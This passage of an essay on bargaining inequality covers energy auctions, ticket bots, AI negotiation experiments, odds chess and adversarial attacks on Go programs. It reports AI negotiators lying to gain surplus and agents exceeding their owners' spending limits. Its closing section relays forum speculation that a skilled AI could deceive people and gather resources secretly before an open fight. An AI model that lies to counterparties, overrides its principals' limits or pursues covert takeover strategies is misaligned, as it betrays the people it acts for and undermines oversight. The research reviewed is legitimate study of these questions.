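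Households compete with data centres for power without making a bid. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year, largely because of expected demand from data centres. For the year after that, it was $329, the most a temporary cap allowed. Customers pay for this through their bills. A household that knows why its bill has gone up can use less power, but it can't outbid a data centre or build a power station.

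Rules for requesting grid connections can separate serious buyers from the rest. Asking a utility for a connection used to cost little, so a developer could ask in several places for the same data centre and hold up others in the queue. In July 2025, Ohio regulators let the utility AEP Ohio require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they requested, whether or not they used it, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from over 30 gigawatts to about 13. The dropped requests were probably mostly duplicates and speculative projects rather than attempts to exclude anyone, but they could still have delayed other customers.

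A rule like this also favours richer companies, because a small company with a real need for power may be unable to promise 12 years of payments, just as the small firm in the auction couldn't bid 100.

### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Performers often charge less for tickets than many fans would pay. More people want tickets at that price than can get them, so the fastest buyers get them and can resell them at a profit. In December 2014, according to New York's attorney general, one broker's software bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in a minute, although the limit was four per customer. Most fans who try for popular shows know about such bots, but knowing about them doesn't help fans enter their card numbers any faster.

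A fan may lose a ticket first to a faster buyer and then to a richer one. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and a fan would pay up to $150 for it. A broker's bot buys the ticket first, and the broker resells it to a richer fan for $300. If the performer had auctioned the ticket, the broker would have made nothing, but the first fan would still have been outbid.

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal in the United States to get around the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order in which buyers are served. It also bans people who took part in this, or should have known about it, from reselling the tickets. The act therefore limits the use of speed and false identities to get tickets, but still allows people to outbid one another.

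The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act along with the states, brought no cases for four years. In January 2021 it settled with three New York brokers for $31 million in penalties, but they had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

The commission brought its next case in August 2025, after President Trump had ordered stricter enforcement. It sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, for allegedly using thousands of accounts to buy 379,776 tickets in about 14 months. The broker allegedly paid nearly $57 million for them and resold some for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, although the limit was six per person. A month later the commission sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing them among other things of letting brokers exceed the limits. Ticketmaster collects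 fees again when brokers resell tickets on its site, so it may have little reason to stop them. The companies dispute the allegations.

With so few cases in the act's first nine years, brokers had little reason to fear being caught. This suggests a problem with enforcement more than with the law itself. In November 2025, Britain's government took a different approach and announced plans to ban resale above the original price. Such a ban would remove the broker's profit, so it could work even if nobody could detect the bots. It would also stop richer fans from paying more to get tickets after a show had sold out.

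### Telling a lack of money from a lack of knowledge

Information had value in this market. A computer maker that had foreseen the memory shortage in October 2025 could have bought chips for $8.70 each instead of paying $48 eleven months later, saving about $39 a chip before storage and borrowing costs.

But the forecast was worth that much only because others hadn't made it. If every buyer had expected the shortage, they would all have tried to stock up, the price would have jumped immediately, and the chips would have gone to whoever could pay the most. Manufacturers are the exception, because if they had foreseen the demand a few years earlier, they could have built more factories and made more memory for everyone.

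Showing that money decided a particular case requires evidence that the loser's beliefs were right at the time, which could come from internal forecasts and purchase requests made before prices rose. It also requires comparing similar companies that had the same information but different amounts of cash. For example, a government might offer loan guarantees to electronics makers with fewer than 500 employees. If companies just below the limit kept their memory supplies and those just above it lost theirs, lack of money would be the likely reason. If the companies with guarantees still chose not to buy at $48, they probably had the money but couldn't make a profit on devices with such expensive chips.

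Auctions are a cleaner test because the bids are recorded. The US government has given small companies discounts when they bid for radio licences. In the example at the start of this section, a 35% discount would let the small firm bid 92 with the same 60 in cash. It would beat the large firm's bid of 80 and pay 52, without learning anything new about the licence or its rival.

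## How much a stronger AI negotiator gains

The two sides in a negotiation have to agree on a price themselves, whereas the rules of an auction determine the winner and the price from the bids. The better negotiator can therefore gain even when both sides have plenty of money. People have begun to use AI agents to negotiate for them. In most experiments, a stronger agent gets its owner a better deal, but how much better depends on the models and their owners' instructions. These experiments rarely test whether someone with a weaker agent would gain from knowing that it is weaker.

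### Bargaining when both sides know everything

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two people who take turns proposing how to divide a fixed surplus. If one refuses a proposal, the other makes the next one, but the delay makes the surplus worth less to both. Each person's discount factor is the fraction of the value that remains after a one-round delay. To someone with a discount factor of 0.90, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Each person knows both discount factors, so neither has anything to learn about the other.

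Let δ₁ be the discount factor of the more patient person and δ₂ that of the less patient one. Call the patient person's share *x* when that person proposes, and the impatient person's share *y* when the roles are reversed. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless:

1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.

Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the patient negotiator has a discount factor of 0.99 and the impatient one 0.90, the patient one gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92% of the surplus, by proposing first and 91% by proposing second. A round's delay would reduce the value of a deal by 10% for the impatient negotiator and by 1% for the patient one. They agree in the first round, and the impatient negotiator ends up with about a tenth as much as the other.

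The impatient person has accurate beliefs and still accepts 8%, because refusing would bring 9% a round later, which is worth no more to them than 8% now. If they became as patient as their rival, perhaps by borrowing enough money to wait comfortably, their share would rise to almost 50%.

A false belief could also raise the weaker side's share. Suppose the impatient person is unshakably convinced that the rival is equally impatient. They would refuse any offer below 47%. A rival who knew this would do best to offer 47% immediately, because holding out would achieve nothing. The mistake works like one of Schelling's commitments, and the weaker side would lose 39% of the surplus if it were corrected. But if the rival expected the mistaken person to learn from a few refusals, it would hold out, and both would lose from the delay.

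People don't bargain quite as the model predicts. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, found that the model predicted behavior poorly if they assumed that people cared only about money. Whoever made the first offer had an advantage whether or not the theory predicted one. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning, fairness and rational calculation all affected the outcome, and that people tended to refuse unfair offers. Someone known to refuse insulting offers on principle may do better than someone who would accept 8%.

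### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

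Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later brought in the goods and exchanged them. Until then, they didn't know which market was real or how the four differed.

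Opus did better than Haiku on most measures. In this table, the p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
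| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average item sold for about $20, so a better agent improved the price by roughly an eighth, whether it was selling or buying. In the real market, people made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so the two price differences would be worth about $14 per person. Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

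The company assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price estimates may overstate how much better it was at haggling, though the owner gains the same amount either way.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Such instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

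Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without the study detecting it. Buyers who gave such instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3 less to about $4 more. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

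The experiment therefore measures a gap in capability, but it doesn't test whether knowing about the gap would have helped. Knowing couldn't have helped once trading began, because owners had no way to intervene. It might have helped beforehand, because people gave their agents minimum prices. Suppose an owner would part with an item for $20 and knows that Haiku will sell it for about $35. Raising the minimum to $50 would increase the owner's gain from about $15 to at least $30 if the item still sold. That would be worthwhile if the chance of a sale at the higher minimum was above 50%.

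### Older models and a better-informed seller

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found large gaps between models in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. They tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3, as both buyers and sellers. The buyer and seller both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, so each result reflects differences in information as well as skill.

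The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. Switching the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while switching the buyer's model changed it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. One possible reason is that a good seller could use its knowledge of the wholesale cost, while even a good buyer had to guess how low the seller could go.

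According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents, even though the sellers knew the cost and the buyers did not. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. Some agents also ignored their limits. In one example, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

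The models in this study are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. In a separate test of six models from one family, Zhu and colleagues found that larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Anthropic later found the same pattern with real goods.

### Whether the model's maker matters more than its rank

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, challenge the idea that the more capable model always gets the better deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over how many units the buyer would order and how much it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The researchers gave each agent a discount factor, as in Rubinstein's model, and told each agent the other's as well as its own.

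When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then matched the three companies' best models against one another. As sellers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%. They conclude that a model's provider is a better predictor of who gains than its capability rank.

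Each of these three models, however, was the most capable of the three from its company. The matches show that models with the same rank within their companies can bargain very differently, but not that a weaker model from one company can beat a stronger one from another, since Gemini-3-Pro may have been a more capable negotiator than Qwen3-Max.

The stronger model did gain when both models came from the same company. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when buying from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52% when they swapped roles. This agrees with Project Deal, where both models also came from one company.

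The discount factors had a larger effect than any choice of model. This table shows the buyer's average share when copies of the same model negotiated:

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The impatient agents did worse than their patient rivals, as theory predicts, even though they knew that they were impatient and their rivals were not. But the splits were much closer to equal than theory predicts, perhaps because both sides leaned towards fairness.

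The paper reports that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus. But the four factors it examined explain only about 15% of all the variation, so patience explains about 14% and the model's rank about 1%. The remaining 85% comes from other differences between models and from chance. The 1% also doesn't measure how much a stronger agent takes from a weaker one, because every model in these negotiations faced a copy of itself. In the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing the discount factors moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, while swapping the models moved it by 17.

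The best discount factor to write into an agent's instructions isn't always the owner's true one. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if their instructions gave it as 0.9. An owner in a hurry could therefore gain from an agent that bargains as if the owner could wait. But the researchers also told the other agent the false figure as fact. In a real market, the other side would have reason to doubt it, and if it did believe the figure, part of its loss would come from deception.

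The three lowest-ranked models reached deals that lost money for one side in 19% of their negotiations, although they were instructed not to. The rate was 0.6% for the middle rank and zero for the top. An automatic check that rejected any loss-making deal could prevent these losses without making the agent a better negotiator.

### What agents do with accurate information

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) kept the models the same and varied the information they were given. They tested ten recent models in a simple negotiation over one item. In one version, the two agents were told only that a mutually profitable price existed. In another, both were told exactly what the item had cost the seller and what it was worth to the buyer.

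Exact information greatly hurt agents that could only accept or reject a single offer. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 69% of the surplus without the exact figures and 97% with them. Sellers who responded to an offer got 27% without the figures and 0.4% with them. These responding sellers knew everything about the contest, but they accepted a share close to zero because rejecting the offer would have left them with nothing.

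The figures helped the agent making the offer because they showed how little the other would accept. Without them, it had to leave some margin in case it guessed wrong, and that margin protected the other agent. Results were somewhat more even when the agents could exchange six messages instead of two. With six messages and exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 75% if they started and 33% if they didn't.

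The researchers also had two agents trade goods in markets where the second agent had more opportunity to increase its own gain at the first's expense. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on both sides, giving both agents exact information raised the second agent's gain by 11% of the maximum total gain and cut the first agent's by 23%.

Information can also fail to help the only side that has it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities. Giving only the seller this list made the buyer better off and the seller worse off.

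The sellers' written reasoning showed that they had understood the list and identified the buyer's priorities early and correctly. But they lacked the skill to profit from this knowledge, and tended to give buyers what they wanted without demanding enough in return. When the researchers then made agents name something to ask for whenever they offered a concession, the final deals were no more efficient.

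*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that an uninformed agent could do better than an informed one. Because it didn't know the other side's limit, it opened with a price beyond that limit in about two-thirds of negotiations. It conceded more later, but not enough to lose its advantage. The informed agent knew a deal was possible and seemed willing to settle. The uninformed agent resembles the stubborn bargainer in Rubinstein's model, who gains from a false belief. However, the effect didn't appear with a smaller model, and it may also depend on how the experiment described the range of likely prices.

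Telling an agent about its weakness might not help either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave agents negotiating over a house different deadlines and alternatives to a deal, and found that the agents largely ignored whether their position was weak or strong. An agent that ignores a weak position won't give in too early, but it may turn down the best deal it can get.

### People who negotiate with AI

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students got 39.7%. In a separate exercise about a job offer with several terms to settle, the students got 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half.

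The students had been coached for the job negotiation immediately beforehand, which may have helped, but the exercises also differed in other ways. When there are several terms to settle, each side can concede what it cares about least, whereas a dollar off a price is a dollar lost by the seller. The students were always the sellers in the property exercise, so some of GPT-5's advantage there could have come from being the buyer. GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

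Some of an AI negotiator's advantage may also come from lying. When different AI models negotiated with one another in the same study, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus. Most of the models lied more often when price was the only issue. Checking the other side's claims could help a person who would otherwise lose money by believing a lie, but it wouldn't help someone whose opponent told the truth and was better at judging when to hold out.

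People also bargain differently when they think an opponent is AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, recruited 2,234 people to divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less. People choosing between one opponent of each kind typically offered more to the one labelled human in their opening proposal.

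This suggests that telling people they are negotiating with an AI could reduce its advantage, because they would offer it less. But the label didn't indicate skill, and all the players had similar abilities. The gap was also nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Someone who relied on a weak agent could therefore face the same penalty without a strong negotiator to make up for it.

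Knowing that the opponent is a computer can also make people give in more. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. An "extortionate" program cooperates often enough to make cooperation profitable for its opponent, but gains three points for every point the opponent gains above the minimum of 1.

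Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that people punished an extortionate program by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this lowered their own scores. These players didn't know their opponent was a computer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, told some players that it was, and let some play for 500 rounds instead of 60.

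Players who knew what they faced, and had 500 rounds to learn, became more cooperative, cooperating in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. The program averaged 2.94 points a round, so its opponents averaged about 1.65. Knowing what they faced probably made these people better off, since they stopped punishing a program that would not play more fairly in response. It also put them further behind the program. The information therefore helped them if their aim was to earn more, but not if it was to avoid losing.

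### Getting help from a better negotiator

People who can't outbargain an AI system could use one themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. All had access to an AI system that played the game better than people do. In one game it suggested trades, in another it commented on trades players had drafted, and in a third it could trade for them.

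Groups earned significantly more only when players could let the AI system trade for them. When it only gave advice, players often changed or ignored its suggestions, even though those suggestions would have created more value than the players' own ideas. Yet 44% of players preferred the version that suggested trades, and 19% preferred to hand over control. Remedies for agentic inequality that give everyone a capable agent may therefore do less than expected if people keep overruling it.

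Players who traded for themselves also earned about 22% more when others handed control to the AI system, because it proposed trades that were good for both sides. They didn't know who was using it. So facing a stronger negotiator isn't always a disadvantage, at least when there are better trades to discover, unlike in a dispute over a single price.

Comparing people and AI systems separately wouldn't have revealed this. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a similar trading game, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of AI agents achieved 62%. No group included both people and agents, so the similar scores don't show which would have gained more in a mixed group.

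### Telling people that their negotiator is weaker

None of these experiments told people that the other side had a better negotiator. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they told players only that the opponent was a computer, not that it was likely to outscore them. The question could be settled with a market like Project Deal, in which everyone faced the same strong agent but had different help:

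| Group | Own agent | What the owner learns beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | Nothing about either agent |
| B | Weak | The other agent is stronger, how it usually bargains, and what people in this position usually get |
| C | Weak | The same facts, plus advice on what limits to set |
| D | Strong | Nothing about either agent |

As in the blockchain wallet trial proposed earlier, comparing A with B would show the value of accurate beliefs, and comparing A with D would show the value of more capability. Comparing B with C would also show the added value of knowing the best reply. If B did nearly as well as D, telling people which model they had would have prevented most of the loss in Project Deal.

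Owners would need a way to act on what they learned. Before the negotiation, each could set a minimum price or take a fixed payment instead of bargaining. They would have to choose in advance because anyone can reject a bad price after seeing it. Suppose the surplus is $60 and a weak agent usually gets $24 of it. An owner who expects an equal split would turn down a payment of $27, while one who knew this would accept it and be $3 better off on average. Varying the payment would show how much of the value of information comes from avoiding negotiations rather than from handling them better.

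The agents would need the same instructions about patience, because those instructions affected the division more than the choice of model did in Liang and Xu's experiments. Using a strong and a weak model from each of several companies would help separate the effect of capability from the habits of one company's models. The researchers would also need to count failed negotiations as zero. Otherwise, a group that set very high minimum prices would look successful because the data would include only its best deals.

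If people's shares of the surplus typically varied by about 20 percentage points around the average, roughly 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The four groups would need about 1,000 people in all, fewer than half as many as Godazgar and colleagues recruited.

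## How large a head start offsets a gap in skill

The negotiation experiments show that a better agent gets its owner a better deal, but not how large an advantage would make up for having a worse agent. A similar question can be tested in chess, because a stronger player can give a weaker one a head start. Anyone who plays a modern chess program can see the whole position and knows that the program is stronger, but doesn't know the best reply.

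### Piece odds and ratings

Chess players call a head start "odds". At knight odds, the stronger player begins without one knight, and at queen odds without the queen. A knight is traditionally valued at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine.

The Elo rating system measures skill by results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score, on average, this fraction of the points:

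1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap, so someone who scores 12.5% has played as if rated 338 points below the opponent. FIDE, the international chess federation, typically rates an international master at about 2400 and a grandmaster at 2500 or more.

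An early test made head starts look very effective. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who guessed their own rating at about 1100, played the program Stockfish with various head starts and found that it couldn't reliably beat them when it started without its queen. Commenters on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. It therefore sets few traps, because a perfect opponent would avoid them.

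Volunteers who work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since trained versions of it for odds games. In a reply to Larry Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Caleb Bash explains that these versions choose the moves likely to score best against an opponent of human strength. They usually avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, which gives the human more chances to go wrong. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs and tunes the bots, estimated in March 2025 that a player had to be roughly an international master to break even against Leela at queen odds with five minutes each. So the blogger's result mostly reflected Stockfish's mistaken assumption about its opponent, and the stronger side gained a lot from accurate beliefs about a weaker rival.

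### Grandmasters with an extra knight

Between 2020 and 2022, four grandmasters played the program Komodo at knight odds, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. All four won, by 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2 (Naphthalin, 2024, *Leela vs GM David Navara*). The next table gives the results of later knight-odds games against Leela. "3+2" means three minutes each plus two seconds per move.

| Opponent | Time limit | Human's points | Leela's points |
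|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | 5+3 | 2 | 0 |
| David Navara, March 2024 | 3+2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| David Navara, March 2024 | 3+1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 10+5 at first, later shorter | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 3+2 | 2 | 8 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3+2 | 2 | 14 |

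Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games and giving himself five rules, such as exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet. He won the first two games so easily that he cut his own time, and then began to struggle. His knowledge of the contest probably helped him win 7–3, but a beginner with the same five rules would not have won by that score.

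Liang had almost the same rating as Navara but faced a newer version of Leela trained for odds. At 3+2, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 400 rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference in their results to the new version. However, the 400-point estimate is based on only 16 games, and Liang may have prepared differently.

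Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, did much better than Caruana, then world number two, because he had an hour instead of three minutes. Leela moved in a second or two throughout. Benjamin won his first two games, but after the first day the organisers let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and he didn't win again. Kaufman says in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that this could be a coincidence.

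*Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that before Nakamura's defeat, others in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version at 3+2. Nakamura later tried again with an extra rook and expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost 9.5 to 4.5, although he moved first in eight of the 14 games. Leela was running on a faster graphics card by then, but Kaufman thought this had helped it only slightly.

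### A queen for a knight

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without one knight. Each player had three minutes, or a similar limit such as two minutes plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second per move.

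Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, was the only player to win the prize. He beat Leela 20–14 at the longer time limit after losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 32–25. Xiong said playing many one-minute games against Leela at queen odds had helped him.

Leela's performance rating (the rating that would predict its actual score) fell by over 100 points after Kaufman added the extra second. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so one second per move gave the winner over a minute more to think. But by then many players had also practiced against the bot, which probably explains some of the change.

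The next challenge began on 21 March. Leela started each game without its two knights, and each side had three minutes, with no time added per move. The prize would go to the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses. Kaufman considered the loss of two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, but still thought the winner would probably have to be one of the world's best blitz players.

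### How the handicap shrinks with time

In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz games prove little because it is too easy to overlook something obvious. Kaufman agrees that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

A tournament on 29 November 2025 tested this with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Nineteen players, most of them at a chess club in Jerusalem, played 38 games against Leela for prize money, 31 at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31, drew eight and lost five, against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela played at blitz speed and up to 12 games at once. Everyone who beat it at rook odds scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

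Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2321 in Jerusalem, compared with 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, so Kaufman put the break-even point at about 2400. A player rated 2400 needs roughly an extra queen for an even match at five minutes each, but only an extra rook at 90 minutes. Kaufman thinks an extra knight would be enough for a strong grandmaster with 90 minutes.

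At rook odds, a player rated 2400 would score about 5% in blitz and about 50% with 90 minutes, so more time alone would prevent many of the blitz losses. A player rated 2000 would score only about 9% even with 90 minutes, and so needs more skill or a larger head start. Kaufman is "pretty sure" that without a head start, every human would lose every game to Leela, unless they played thousands.

Skill and time can't be fully separated, because part of being good at chess is finding good moves quickly. Extra time also helps less the more of it a player has. Kaufman estimated that tripling Nakamura's time would add about 200 rating points to his performance, but Nakamura's 14–2 defeat implied a deficit of 338. Kaufman thought Nakamura might have lost by only 13–3 if he hadn't resigned some games early, but that would still imply a deficit of about 255. So Kaufman's earlier guess that ten minutes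 each would make the match about even seems to slightly overestimate Nakamura's chances.

A given amount of material doesn't seem to offset a fixed amount of skill either. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) valued a knight at 3 points of material and a rook at 4.6, with each point worth about 70 rating points. At that rate, the break-even rating should fall by about 110 when the head start increases from a knight to a rook, and by another 100 from a rook to two knights. Kaufman's estimates after Jerusalem imply falls of about 200 and 400. The second is especially uncertain, because Leela had played only five games at two-knight odds there, three against underrated juniors. Even so, the effect of a small head start could be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

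### The flaw in Go programs

Go provides evidence that a weaker player can beat a far stronger one without a head start. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a program that was trained only to beat KataGo and did so in 97% of games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that human amateurs easily beat the attacking program.

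In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets the Go program KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to detect the danger. Searching for longer does not reliably help, since the attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the people who discovered the attack learned to do it without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

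Here, knowing one attack was almost enough to win. The attack worked because it was a plan that an ordinary player could follow. Knowing that KataGo was stronger would not have helped, nor would most facts about its style. Finding the attack was harder than using it, but the researchers could test KataGo on any position and train against a copy that didn't learn from its defeats, which a rival in business or war would rarely allow.

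KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Computing power used to train it, relative to the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 92% | 8% |
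| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | Under 5% |

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the same kind of attack beat it as well. The defences made attacks harder when the program searched more. At about 65,000 positions per move, the best attackers won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024 and 42% against the program that had gone through nine rounds. These are still high win rates for attackers that play Go badly, and most of the attackers used variations on the original ring. The tests don't cover KataGo's newer networks, which may be more resistant.

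The value of knowing about a rival's flaw depends on whether the rival also knows about it. The first attack on the Go program KataGo won nearly every game, but it won none after KataGo had trained against it, and the attackers had to find a variation. They could keep doing so because finding a new variation took much less computation than training the defence.

A milder weakness of Leela's odds bots is that they often accept a draw by repetition when they are far behind. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who plays them frequently, took advantage of this at rook odds by blocking the board with pawns and moving a piece back and forth. He drew five of 14 games at 3+2, as many as Nakamura did, and lost the other nine.

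### How far board games resemble other conflicts

Odds chess limits Yudkowsky's argument about predictable defeat, since the prediction fails once the weaker player has enough extra pieces. We can't tell from chess whether people's initial lead in resources over an advanced AI system is more like an extra knight or an extra queen, partly because chess leaves out so much of what happens in real conflicts.

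Some of the omissions make resources look more protective than they are. A chess player must begin with the pieces in full view, but one LessWrong commenter points out that a clever rival with few resources would be foolish to start an open fight. It would do better to make allies, deceive people and gather resources in secret until it was ready. Chess players also take turns, so a fast program has to wait while a human thinks. Another commenter imagines a rival that could make a thousand moves for every one of ours. Against such a rival, we would not have the extra time that helped Benjamin.

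Other omissions make skill look more powerful than it is. Governments, unlike chess players, can change the rules when they are losing. The commenters argued about Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to forge British banknotes. One thought that a more ruthless version could have wrecked the British economy. Another replied that the government could have issued new notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's savings. Alliances can also favour the side with more resources, if its members act together. And an AI system that depends on people for electricity may not be able to survive a missile strike on its data centre, however intelligent it is.

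Chance also limits what skill can do. A highly skilled forecaster has little advantage over an ordinary one in predicting the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow too large. Skill can also matter less when a game is simple. In noughts and crosses, any competent player can draw against a perfect one. The real world offers many more possible actions than chess, but many of them are useful only if one can predict their results. Some commenters expected the greater number of actions to make intelligence much more of an advantage than it is in chess, which may be true of inventing a new technology.

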